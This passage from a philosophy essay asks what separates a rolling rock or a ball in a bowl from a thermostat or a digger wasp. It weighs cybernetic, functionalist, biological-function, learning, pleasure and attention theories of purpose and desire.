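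It isn't clear that lack of feedback should disqualify the rock, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also described purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast to adjust its aim on the way. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a signal from the goal only has to start the movement, while in the stronger sense signals have to keep guiding it.

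### Taylor's objection and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that these definitions would give almost anything a purpose. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. Taylor also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and everything that comes to rest stands in some spatial relation to something. In that sense, a rock that stops at the bottom of the hill has reached its goal, and so has a rock that stops against a tree halfway down.

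The definition is also too strict in some cases. Nahas cites the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's 1918 example of hunting for a pin when there is no pin. The search has a purpose, but the searcher can't end up in any relation to a pin that doesn't exist. A thermostat raises a similar difficulty, since a room at 72°F is a condition, not an object the thermostat could approach.

*Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's criticism in 1950, along with Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Rosenblueth and Wiener still held that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about what the actor is like inside. If a car is chasing a man, they asked, what difference does it make to our analysis whether a person or a mechanism is driving?

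Nahas notes that they also conceded that passive behaviour can have a purpose, and revised their classification to include cases such as the movement of a compass needle. This removes one of the two reasons for excluding the rock, since a compass needle supplies no energy of its own. If someone pushes the needle aside, it swings back toward north, just as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the lowest point. If the needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why the ball doesn't.

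Feedback won't exclude the ball either, at least as Rosenblueth and colleagues defined it. They said that feedback is present when the difference between an object's current state and its final state controls its behaviour. The further the ball is from the lowest point, the harder the bowl pushes it back. For small distances, and ignoring friction, the force is

F = −(mg/R) x

Here x is the ball's distance from the lowest point, m its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and R the radius of the bowl. The minus sign means the force always points back toward the centre. The ball's "error" controls what it does at every moment, and more smoothly than in a thermostat, which can only turn things on and off.

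Rosenblueth and colleagues could object that feedback requires signals from the goal and that the bottom of the bowl sends none, but this would exclude the thermostat as well as the ball. A thermostat set to 72°F in a 66°F room senses only the present temperature and gets no signal from the goal. The requirement suits a torpedo, which can pick up the noise of the ship it is chasing. A more natural objection is that the thermostat has a sensor and the ball doesn't, but Rosenblueth and Wiener can't say this because they had ruled out looking at how things work inside.

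Taylor gave the final reply in the same issue. He admitted that he should have explained what he meant by "purpose", but denied that this weakened his criticisms. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when it comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit. When a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

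Taylor's proposal excludes the rock only if we already know that rocks have no desires, so it can't help us say what a desire is, though it may be a good account of purpose. Nahas avoids this circularity by starting from agents, which he describes as systems that pursue a way of life. He holds that a goal must originate in an agent, and that a machine's purposes come from the people who make or use it. Hans Jonas, a philosopher Nahas draws on, had accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. Nahas's view would exclude both the rock and the thermostat, so anyone who thinks there is an important difference between them still has to find it elsewhere.

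### Persistence, plasticity and independence

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for the difference in how a system is organised. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and a later essay, "Teleology Revisited" (1977), he developed earlier ideas of R. B. Braithwaite and Gerd Sommerhoff into three conditions for a process to be directed to a goal:

- persistence: the system still reaches the outcome when something disturbs it, because it changes in a way that makes up for the disturbance
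- plasticity: the system can reach the outcome by different routes or from different starting points
- independence: the variables that the process depends on could, as far as the laws of nature go, have had different values from one another at the same moment

The human body meets all three when it regulates its temperature. Its temperature holds steady in hot and cold weather, and it can warm itself by shivering or by narrowing the blood vessels near the skin. A cold body shivers because its nerves connect cold to shivering, not because the laws of physics require it to.

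A ball in a bowl meets the persistence condition easily. Push it from any side and it comes back. The thermostat meets it too, since it runs the furnace for longer if someone leaves a window open. (Someone could object that the ball does nothing to make up for the push and that the push simply wears off. But the force on the ball does change, and it changes in the direction needed to bring the ball back.)

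Plasticity doesn't distinguish the ball from the thermostat. If plasticity requires only that a system can start from different places and follow different paths, the ball qualifies at least as well as the thermostat. It can start anywhere on the side of the bowl, and it may roll straight down or spiral. If plasticity requires several means to the same end, the ball fails because it can only roll. But the thermostat fails too because, as Bennett pointed out, it has only one way to warm a cold room.

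The condition that separates them is independence. Suppose that the room's temperature T changes according to this equation:

dT/dt = −k(T − T₀) + qH

T₀ is the temperature outside, k measures how fast heat leaks through the walls, and q is how fast the furnace warms the room. H is 1 when the furnace is on and 0 when it is off. The equation doesn't determine H. The furnace could be on or off in a room at 66°F, and it will be off if someone cuts the wire. The thermostat adds a second rule, that H is 1 whenever T is below 70°F. The ball has no second rule and no separate connection that could be missing. Its distance from the lowest point already determines, through the equation for F, how hard the bowl pushes it back.

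Nahas describes a thought experiment by the psychologist Edwin Holt that shows the same thing in a simple animal. Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light receptor on each side, each connected to the fin on the opposite side. When light strikes one receptor, the opposite fin flaps and turns the creature toward the light. If each receptor is connected to the fin on its own side instead, the creature turns away from the light, even though its receptors and fins are the same. Similarly, swapping a thermostat's wires would make it heat a hot room and cool a cold one.

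Energy alone also separates the ball from the thermostat, but it groups the Sun with the thermostat. The ball returns with energy that the push gave it, while the furnace burns fuel that the cold didn't supply. This was the original distinction between active and passive behaviour. The Sun also uses its own fuel to keep its output steady. If its core produced energy a little too fast, the core would expand and cool, and fusion would slow down. If it produced energy too slowly, the core would contract and heat up, and fusion would speed up. But the rate of fusion follows directly from the core's temperature, density and composition. No separate mechanism connects them, so the Sun fails the independence condition, as the ball does.

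| | Supplies its own energy | Returns after a disturbance | Has several means | Has a separate controlling connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling rock | no | only after small ones | no | no |
| Ball in a bowl | no | yes | no | no |
| The Sun | yes | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat with furnace | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Human body | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Whether something meets the independence condition depends on what we hold fixed. A thermostat fails if we hold its wiring fixed, because the temperature then determines whether the furnace is on. A ball in a bowl passes if we let the bowl's shape vary, because the same distance from the centre can then go with a different force. If the bowl were a dome, the ball would even roll away from the centre, just as a heating system with its wires swapped would push the temperature away from its setting.

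The best way to distinguish a thermostat from a ball settling in a bowl is that we can change the thermostat's wiring without changing the room, the walls or the furnace. We can't change how the bowl pushes the ball without changing the bowl, which is also the ball's surroundings. The heating system has one part that regulates and another that is regulated, whereas the bowl does both jobs. This difference seems real, but we can see it only by looking at how the system is built, so anyone who defines purpose by behaviour alone can't use it.

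### A utility function for any behaviour

So far we have considered a natural goal for the rock, reaching the bottom. A harder problem arises if we can choose any goal after seeing what the rock does.

Economists and decision theorists describe what someone wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. A policy specifies what a system does in each situation, and it is optimal for a utility function if no other policy achieves higher utility on average. One appealing definition is that a system wants whatever outcome ranks highest under a utility function for which its policy is optimal.

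Anyone can construct such a function for a rock. Let h be a complete history of what happens to the rock and what it does, and let π be the policy that the rock in fact follows (roll when on a slope, stop when stuck, and so on). Then define:

u(h) = 1 if every move in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

The average utility of a policy is the sum of u(h) over all histories, each multiplied by its probability under that policy. If the rock follows π, every history that can occur contains only moves that π prescribes, so each has a utility of 1. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the average utility is also 1. No policy can do better, because u is never more than 1. The rock is therefore a perfect maximiser, whatever the hill is like. The proof uses no facts about rocks, so it also applies to a thermostat, a broken thermostat and Nora.

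A constant utility function is an even simpler example. Let u(h) = 5 for every history h. Then every policy has an average utility of 5, so every policy is optimal. A being with this function doesn't prefer anything to anything else, yet it counts as an ideal maximiser. Being optimal for some utility function therefore can't be enough for wanting something.

The construction fails as an explanation for the same reason the lectern's supposed desire did, which is that we chose it to fit behaviour we already knew. Dennett observed that astrologers' predictions sometimes come true because they are so vague that almost any event would confirm them. The rock's utility function isn't vague, but it is just as safe from refutation, because we would have written a different function if the rock had stopped against the tree.

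Suppose a thermostat can heat, cool or do nothing at each whole degree from 40°F to 100°F. With three options at each of 61 temperatures, there are 3⁶¹ possible policies, or about 10²⁹. Describing one of them takes about 97 answers to yes-or-no questions. A utility function of the kind just described also takes 97, because it only restates the policy. But if we know that the furnace heats the room and the cooling system cools it, we can say that the thermostat keeps the room between 70°F and 74°F. Those two numbers determine the whole policy, and choosing them takes about 11 answers.

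So we might require a utility function to be much shorter than the policy it explains. Some researchers have built formal measures of goal-directedness on similar ideas. This requirement excludes the artificial goal, a construction that others have used to criticise the argument that a rational AI must pursue goals. But it doesn't exclude the natural goal. "As low as possible" is very short, and it predicts fairly well what rocks do on hills. It fails when a rock gets stuck in a ravine with lower ground beyond, but "always downhill from here" is just as short and allows for that.

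Many physical systems can be described with short goals of this kind. When a ray of light passes from air into water, it bends so that its trip takes less time than it would by any nearby path. We can calculate the angle by supposing that the light wants to arrive early, much as Dennett's electrician supposed that lightning wants the best way to ground. This supposition is brief and gives exact predictions, but hardly anyone concludes that light has desires. A definition of desire that requires only a short and accurate description is therefore still too permissive.

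### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument against definitions that depend on a system's internal workings. He had helped to found functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A functionalist might say that Nora's desire for tea is the state that makes her put the kettle on when she believes this will get her tea, and that goes away once she has drunk some. The state could be made of neurons or silicon. The theory was partly inspired by computers, and a functionalist can describe a mind as a finite automaton, a device with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them.

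In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings affect, implements every finite automaton. His example was an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes:

A B A B A B A

Over the same seven minutes, a rock's atoms are always moving, and light and gravity from outside keep affecting it, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If s₁ is the collection of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection in the second, and so on, we can define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock is then in A for the first minute, B for the second, and so on to the end, which is the same order as the automaton's states. Each state also causes the next, because the rock's physical state and the influences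 on it cause its later states.

The same method works for any other sequence. Suppose a functionalist describes Nora's afternoon as three states: wanting tea with the kettle cold, wanting tea with the kettle on, and drinking contentedly. We can divide the rock's afternoon into three parts and give them the same labels. If having a desire only requires going through the right sequence of states, then the rock wanted tea during the first two parts.

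The obvious reply is that the rock lacks the right inputs and outputs, which a functionalist can require as well as the right inner states. Putnam accepted that this excludes the rock, but he argued that it doesn't save functionalism. By the same method of assigning states, anything with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them. The inner states then make no difference to whether something has a desire, and functionalism becomes a form of behaviourism. This would remove the difference between a rat that presses a lever because it wants the food pellet and one that presses it out of habit. If both have pressed the lever in the same way so far, we could assign the first rat's states to the second.

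David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that Putnam's labels fit only what actually happened, while an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rule is that A leads to B, the system must go from A to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. If someone had kicked Putnam's rock in the third minute, it would have gone into a physical state that belongs to neither A nor B, and Putnam's construction doesn't specify what it would have done next. By contrast, if the room had cooled at nine o'clock instead of ten, a working thermostat would have started the furnace at nine. The rats would also behave differently if the pellets made them sick.

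Putnam's version of the argument fails if we also require the right counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, to be true. Chalmers himself then showed that this requirement isn't quite enough. Suppose the rock contains something that changes steadily whatever happens around it, like a clock, and something that keeps whatever value it starts with, like a dial. We let each dial setting stand for a different starting state of the automaton, and label each combination of dial setting and clock reading with the state the automaton would have reached by that time from that start. The counterfactuals are then true, because if the dial had been on another setting, the rock would have gone through the sequence that belongs to that starting state. Chalmers thought that many ordinary objects probably have something that could serve as a clock and a dial, so automata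 without inputs are still much too easy to implement. A similar construction works for automata with inputs if the object also keeps a record of past inputs.

Chalmers concluded that Putnam's description of the automaton was too crude because it treated each state as a single label with no parts. He proposed describing a mind or a program as a list of parts, each with its own state and each affecting the others in definite ways. A physical system implements that description only if it has a distinct part for each item on the list and those parts affect one another as described, both in actual circumstances and in other possible ones. Even a fairly small automaton of this kind has a great many possible combinations of states, so it would be remarkable if a rock satisfied all the conditions.

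The thermostat meets the conditions for a very small description with two parts, the strip and the furnace. Each part has two states and affects the other. A clock and a dial can't serve as the two parts because neither responds to anything.

### What would exclude the rock?

Chalmers was writing about computation and Nagel about goals, but both required separate parts with a real connection between them. The artificial goals and Putnam's labels are easier to exclude, because we can't use them to predict what the rock would do if we moved or kicked it. We can rule them out by requiring that the goal be stated without consulting the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and that the system would still head for that goal in other circumstances.

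That doesn't exclude the goal of getting downhill, because the rock would have rolled down the other side if we had put it there. To exclude that goal too, a definition of desire has to require that some part of the system responds to the system's circumstances and changes what the system does as a result. It also has to be possible for that response to be different or missing while everything else stays the same. No part of an ordinary rock responds in this way. The slope moves the rock, and when it no longer does, the rock stays where it is.

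Being made of stone doesn't affect whether something can want things. Suppose someone hollows out a boulder and puts in a battery, a tilt sensor and a heavy weight on a motor. Whenever the boulder stops on a slope, the sensor starts the motor, which swings the weight until the boulder tips free. If we disconnected the sensor, the boulder would get stuck like any other. Under the definition just given, this boulder has as good a claim to want to get downhill as a thermostat has to want a warm room.

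*The Things We Do* uses the flush toilet as its first example of a feedback-control device, and compares it to an ancient water clock built by Ktesibios, who needed to keep a vessel filled to a constant level. In a common design, a float sinks as the tank empties and opens a valve, which closes when the water lifts the float again. The float and the valve are separate parts, and a plumber can disconnect them. Anyone who thinks it absurd to say that the tank wants to be full must explain what desire requires beyond a mechanism like this, and a thermostat may well lack that too.

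## Which theories of desire exclude the thermostat?

A thermostat and a toilet tank each have a part that responds to circumstances and changes what the system does. Anyone who denies that these systems have desires has to say what else desire requires. Philosophers have proposed belief, an evolved function, learning, pleasure, a sense that something is good, and a certain pattern of attention. Any of these requirements can exclude the thermostat, but it may also exclude things that do seem to have desires, or admit a slightly improved thermostat.

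### Acting on a belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theories define desire by action. They start from Anscombe's remark that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. But a person can want something without trying to get it. Janet, for example, craves a mango but has none at home and can't face going to the shop. On the simplest theory, therefore, to desire p is only to be disposed to bring p about. Under this theory, a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, and the wasp, the rat, the thermostat and even the rolling rock have desires, if we count what they do as acting.

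The usual fix is to add belief to the definition, so that something desires p if it tends to do whatever it believes would probably bring p about. The woman with a stutter then no longer counts as desiring to stutter, because her stuttering doesn't result from a belief about how to produce a stutter.

On a careless reading, a rock still meets the new definition of desire. It has no beliefs, so there are no actions it believes would get it downhill, and it trivially performs all of them. The definition has to mean that if the thing came to believe an action would bring p about, it would tend to perform that action, and a rock has no such tendency.

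In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) argued that a person's reason for acting consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action would produce it. His account of direction of fit doesn't clearly exclude the thermostat, which comes close to meeting it if the bend of the strip counts as the belief and the position of the furnace contact as the desire. The bend also has to serve as the perception, so the thermostat has no separate perception that could conflict with its belief. But to start the furnace for a reason, the thermostat would also have to believe that closing the switch will warm the room, and it has no such belief.

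Suppose the furnace has run out of gas. The room cools to 60°F and then to 50°F, and the strip keeps pressing against its contact. Nothing in the thermostat would change even if it became obvious that closing the switch does not warm the room. So by Smith's own standard, the thermostat has no belief that closing the switch warms the room. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* does credit a thermostat with the thought that closing the switch will make the room warmer, but he puts "thinks" and "wants" in quotation marks.

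This is a respectable reason to exclude thermostats, but it excludes only the simplest ones. Suppose we add a timer that disconnects the furnace if it runs for an hour without warming the strip. The device now has a state that lasts only as long as running the furnace warms the strip, and that state is about as good a candidate for a belief as the bend of the strip. If adding a timer is enough to turn a device that merely warms a room into one that wants the room warm, few people will think the theory captures what they mean by desire.

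A defender might answer that a timer's state is no more a belief than the strip's bend is. That may be right, but then the thermostat is excluded by a theory of belief rather than by the theory of desire, and we still need to know what that theory of belief is. Requiring beliefs might also exclude babies, since an infant a few days old who cries for milk probably doesn't believe that crying brings milk. One can say that she would do whatever she believed would bring it, if she had such beliefs, but the same is true of the thermostat that Dennett imagined improving.

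The contrast between belief and desire may also be less sharp than Smith needs. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, objects that one state can have both directions of fit if they concern different things. A woman who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason against it, and the same belief disposes her to be faithful. A thermostat's metal strip is a crude parallel, since its bending in the cold both tracks the temperature and starts the furnace. If Bromwich is right, we can't identify a system's desires just by finding what disposes it to act.

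### Fodor on paramecia

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on inner representations. Critics complained that he had no principled way to avoid attributing representations to simpler and simpler systems, which gave him a reason to deny that very simple systems have beliefs. If a person's inner states represent things, perhaps those of a paramecium (a single-celled pond organism) do too, and then those of a thermostat. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989) extends the series to paper clips, which Fodor would have no good reason to exclude if the complaint were sound.

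Fodor's reply, in a 1986 article called "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations", depends on a distinction between "nomic" properties, which figure in laws of nature, and properties that don't. Temperature and brightness are nomic. Being a crumpled shirt is not, because crumpled shirts come in every colour and in endless shapes, and no law describes their effects on eyes or on anything else. When a paramecium turns away from bright light, a law connecting light with movement can explain the whole episode. No such law is available to explain how a man notices a crumpled shirt on the floor. He must detect properties that do figure in laws, such as edges and colours, and work out from them that this is a shirt. Fodor thought that only something with mental representations could do this.

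The thermostat responds only to temperature, so it belongs with the paramecium. A rat that learns its way around a cage with levers, tones and pellets is at least a candidate for the other group.

*Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* concludes that counterexamples leave the argument undecided. One possible counterexample is a vending machine that accepts quarters. Being a genuine quarter depends on who minted the coin, which is not part of any law of physics. Fodor would presumably say that the machine responds only to weight and diameter, because a metal disc of the right size will fool it. But a good enough painting of a crumpled shirt will fool a man, so by the same reasoning he ought to count as responding only to edges and colours.

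The man, however, can walk up to the painting, touch it, or ask somebody, and he will then change his mind, while the vending machine has only two or three measurements and no way of getting more. This difference is close to Bennett's point about animals that can get food in many ways, and it is also a matter of degree. It separates people from thermostats by a wide margin but doesn't establish where in between representation starts.

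### What a state is for

Even with belief added, the theory also gets a human case wrong. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, and his nerves dispose him to serve in exactly that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, so the theory wrongly implies that he wants one.

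A natural reply is that something has gone wrong with this player, and that beliefs aren't supposed to work like that. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau built this reply into their definitions of desire. In their theories, a state is a desire if its biological function is to produce actions that bring about the thing desired. A state can have that function even if it never succeeds. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because animals still have hearts as a result of earlier hearts' pumping. The player's belief about double faults causes them, but that isn't its function, so these theories don't count it as a desire to double-fault.

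The theory works well for living things. The state that makes a wasp drag crickets to her burrow exists because it helped her ancestors feed their young, so on this theory she wants to get the cricket in, even if she goes about it foolishly. A rat likewise wants its food pellet. A rock has no desires, since nothing about it exists because of what it did for earlier rocks.

A thermostat has a function too, since somebody designed it to keep a room warm. Whether it has a desire depends on whether a designer's purpose can stand in for natural selection. One objection is that the designer's purpose is itself a desire, so explaining desire by function and function by desire seems circular. The explanation avoids circularity if the designer's desires get their functions from natural selection and the thermostat gets its function from her. The thermostat would then want a warm room, but its desire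 would derive from hers.

Thermostats also have a history that looks much like selection. Manufacturers kept copying the designs that held a room's temperature steady and dropped those that didn't. A thermostat made this year has a bimetallic strip partly because earlier strips worked, much as animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood. Someone could insist that only living things have the kind of function that desire requires. In that case no machine could want anything, however it behaved, and we would know this without examining any machines.

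Even within biology, the definition seems too broad if having a function is enough to make a state a desire. Sweating exists because it cools the body, and the states that produce it have the function of keeping the body near 37°C. But a person doesn't count as wanting to be at 37°C just because they sweat. The definition could exclude sweating by requiring that a state perform its function by combining with beliefs about how to get things done. That seems right, but it brings back the earlier question of what counts as a belief.

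The best-known objection concerns an imaginary creature with no history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact duplicate of Nora. The duplicate walks to the nearest house and puts the kettle on. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that, for philosophers in Millikan's tradition, a state needs the right past to be about anything. The right inner structure and present connections to the surroundings are not enough. On this view, the duplicate does not want tea. Defenders can say that biology classifies by history all the time, and that we shouldn't trust our reactions to something that will never happen. The result is still strange, because no test on the duplicate could show that it lacked the desire.

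### Learning to respond

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), also made desire depend on history, but on the history of the individual. He distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on the furnace, the triggering cause is that the room got cold. The structuring cause is that someone wired the thermostat's strip to the furnace, which explains why cold starts the furnace rather than opening the garage door.

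The strip's bend indicates the temperature, which is surely why the engineer used it. But what the strip indicates made a difference only because the engineer knew about it. In Dretske's view, an inner state counts as a belief only if what it indicates explains, through the system's own history, why the state now causes what it does.

Learning can bring this about without a designer. Suppose a rat gets a pellet for pressing a lever, but only while a tone is sounding. Some state of the rat's brain indicates the tone. At first this state has no particular connection with pressing, but because presses during the tone bring food, the connection gets stronger until the state regularly produces a press. The state then makes the rat press partly because it indicates the tone. For Dretske, the desire is the state that made food rewarding. A rat that had just eaten its fill would have learned little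 from the same presses.

The thermostat therefore has no desires on Dretske's theory, and this doesn't depend on its being simple or made of metal. But the theory also denies that desires explain inborn behaviour, as Dretske accepted. He thought natural selection can explain why the world contains wasps with certain wiring, but not why this particular wasp has it. Similarly, auditions explain why a choir contains only people who can sing, but they didn't teach anyone to sing. A newborn's first cry for milk would then have no desire behind it. One could reply that the first few cries are reflexes that soon become something more as the baby learns, but many parents would find it hard to believe that a screaming baby doesn't want milk.

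### Did Fabre's wasps learn?

If learning is what matters, the digger wasp is the case to examine, because it isn't clear whether she learns. Fabre found one stubborn colony that repeated the visit as long as he kept moving the cricket, and a quicker one that stopped after two or three disappointments. When he returned to the stubborn colony a year later, the new generation was just as stubborn. The day after he tested the quick colony, he fooled the wasps at another site every time. He concluded that the quick colonies were exceptional families, and that cleverness or dullness was inherited.

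Fabre's explanation is a reason not to treat the clever wasps as learners. If a colony inherits the habit of giving up after two or three failures, a wasp that changes her routine is still following an inherited rule, though a longer one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the same possibility and adds that it would be strange for two colonies of one species to differ greatly in intelligence.

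Later tests, which Keijzer collected, add a little evidence. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp of a related species on several days. On the first day she repeated her visit four times and then pulled the grasshopper in. The next day she pulled it in after the Peckhams had moved it four times, and on the last day after seven. If she had learned on the first day that the visit was useless, she should have given it up sooner on later days, but she didn't. It was only one wasp, but the pattern looks more like a routine weakening with repetition than like learning.

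Walter Teschner, however, found that wasps of a caterpillar-hunting species dropped the visit after three or four repetitions at most. Some of them used the trip inside to turn round, so to skip it they had to find another way to turn. One wasp had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away while she turned. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned round. It is hard to see how an inherited rule could explain this.

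The most impressive result comes from Gerard Baerends, who studied wasps that keep several nests going at once, each with a larva that needs a different amount of food. He replaced the natural nests with plaster ones so that he could add or remove caterpillars before the wasp's inspection. What she found changed how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the day after. Some state of the wasp therefore carried information about a particular nest for a day, while she was mostly elsewhere. A thermostat has no comparable state, because its strip keeps no trace of the cold once it warms up.

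So the wasp has something a lot like a memory of what her young need, and it guides what she does. Under Dretske's theory, she has a desire only if the memory's influence on her behavior was learned rather than inborn, and these experiments don't settle which it was. Under the biological-function theory, she can have a desire either way.

### Desire as the source of reward

Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory, in which desires don't merely set learning going. To desire p just is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which an animal comes to repeat what has paid off. A simple version of the process goes like this. Let V be how much reward the rat's brain expects from pressing the lever, r the reward that it registers when it presses, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. After each press,

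V becomes V + α(r − V)

Suppose that V starts at 0, a pellet gives r = 1, and α is 0.5. V is 0.5 after one pellet, 0.75 after two, and 0.875 after three. The learning signal, r − V, shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the rat comes to expect the pellet. The same formula applies to a rat that learns for food and one that learns for company, but different events make r high for each. Schroeder roughly identifies what each rat wants with those events.

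Schroeder's main reason is scientific. He thinks that the signs of desire in action, pleasure and attention have a common cause in the brain system that releases dopamine, and that this system produces the learning signal. Carolyn Morillo agreed about the common cause but identified the system's activity with pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the evidence favours Schroeder. For instance, rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system.

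The thermostat fails this test because it has no V to adjust. The rat passes, and the wasp is again in doubt. But many people think the theory identifies desire with the wrong thing. It implies that something could want sunny days as long as representations of sunshine drove its learning, even if it was not moved to do anything about the weather, felt no better when the sun came out, and didn't mind the clouds. Schroeder's defence is that "desire" may be like the name of a natural substance. People could use the word "water" correctly for centuries without knowing what water was, and what it turned out to be had little to do with how they had learned the word.

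I would be more worried that Schroeder's theory, though it seems demanding, admits too much. A thermostat with a clock could choose how long before six o'clock to start the furnace. Each evening it would register r = 1 if the room was in range at six and r = 0 if it wasn't, then adjust its estimate for each starting time by the formula above. This would take only a few lines of code. Unless "representation" means something much richer than a stored reading, the theory implies that this thermostat wants the room to be warm at six. Schroeder could require richer representations, as Fodor did, but that requirement would then be the main reason the theory excluded the thermostat.

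### Creatures that feel but cannot act

If asked why a thermostat doesn't want anything, most people will say that it doesn't feel anything. According to the pleasure theory, that is the full explanation. On this theory, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, and displeasure in its seeming that not p. Since only a disposition is required, someone can have a desire without feeling it at the moment.

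Galen Strawson supported the theory with a story about the Weather Watchers. As *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes it, they are intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and beliefs, but they can't do anything. When clouds gather, a Weather Watcher who has been hoping for sun is disappointed. It seems obvious that she wanted sun and that she has no disposition to bring it about. Human beings have desires like this too. Someone may want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does.

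One reply is that a Weather Watcher would make the sun shine if she could. But as Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires*, if the conditions that trigger a disposition can include acquiring entirely new powers, then everyone who wants something trivially has a disposition to bring it about. We are then inferring the disposition from the desire, so it can't explain the desire.

Strawson's Weather Watchers story is a stronger argument against the action theory than for the pleasure theory. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that it defeats the view of wanting as a disposition to act, but finds little argument in Strawson for the claim that wanting is tied to pleasure. The Weather Watchers have thoughts and emotions as well as pleasures, so their wanting sun could consist in any of these. Strawson also argues separately that nothing can be about anything without consciousness. Anyone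 who accepts that will exclude the thermostat, whether or not wanting is tied to pleasure.

Explaining desire by pleasure may also be circular. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, most philosophers explain pleasure by desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. If they are right, we can't then explain desire by pleasure. *Pleasure and Desire* instead treats pleasure as a kind of perception that carries information about how good or bad something is for the animal's survival. We could describe that perception without mentioning wants, which would avoid the circularity.

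The rock and the thermostat fail the pleasure test if, as nearly everyone assumes, they feel nothing. The rat very probably passes. We don't know whether the wasp does, and moving her cricket again wouldn't tell us. The theory excludes the thermostat, as most people want, but it makes it as hard to know what a wasp wants as to know what it is like to be one.

### Seeming good, and holding attention

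The theory that desiring p is believing that p is good already has difficulty accounting for the desires of rats and infants. It excludes the thermostat only when combined with a stricter view of belief than McCarthy's, since he was willing to attribute to thermostats beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...".

David Lewis raised a more technical difficulty. Let A be the proposition that Nora drinks tea and G the proposition that her drinking tea would be good. Suppose that how much she desires A always equals the probability that she gives to G. In the decision theory that Lewis used, the value of A is the value she expects if A is true, so learning that A is true doesn't change it. It follows that learning A mustn't change the probability of G either. In symbols,

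P(G | A) = P(G)

This equation has to hold whatever else she learns, but it can't. Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. If Nora learns that at least one of them is true, the probability of G rises to 2/3, because G is true in two of the three equally likely remaining cases. If she then learns A, the probability of G falls back to 1/2. The equation now fails, although Nora has done nothing irrational. Some philosophers respond by changing how the theory equates desire with belief, while others doubt that decision theory captures the right notion of desire.

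Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the problem by saying that a desire is an appearance of goodness, not a belief in it. A smoker can believe that a cigarette would be bad for her while it still looks good to her, much as a straight stick in water still looks bent. This fits the experience of temptation well. It helps less with the rat, because it isn't clear that anything appears good to a rat, as opposed to edible. If looking edible is enough, we have to explain why a cold room doesn't appear too cold to a thermostat.

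T. M. Scanlon defines desire in terms of attention. In his sense, someone desires p when the thought of p keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention keeps going to considerations that seem to count in favour of p. This describes craving tea very well. It also gives a fairly good reason for excluding the thermostat, which monitors one temperature all the time and couldn't be distracted from it, so a desire would have nothing to redirect.

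Scanlon claimed only that this is enough for having a desire. As a full definition, it would be too narrow. Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game, finds her attention drawn to the score and to people discussing the game, not only to reasons why a win would be good. We could broaden the theory to cover any information that bears on p. A hungry rat would then qualify, since the smell of food distracts it from other things. But so, arguably, would a computer that interrupts other tasks whenever a message about p arrives. The narrower version excludes both the computer and the rat because it requires a grasp of reasons.

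### Enough of the usual signs

In a holistic theory, no single feature is essential to desire, and to want something is to show enough of the usual signs of wanting it, such as acting on beliefs about how to get it, enjoying it, thinking it good and noticing things relevant to it. Nora shows all of these signs, a Weather Watcher all but one, the rat several, and the thermostat only a weak version of one. The theory therefore explains better than any of the others why people hesitate over whether the thermostat has desires and then mostly say it doesn't.

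The weak point is the word "enough", because nobody has said how many signs are enough or how to weigh them against each other. Someone who thinks feeling matters most will weigh them differently from someone who thinks action does. It is also not obvious why these particular signs belong on the list, unless the reason is that they occur together in us.

In the table, "yes" means the object has a desire of some kind according to the theory. For every theory with a "no" for the thermostat, the last column lists something its supporters have to accept or explain away.

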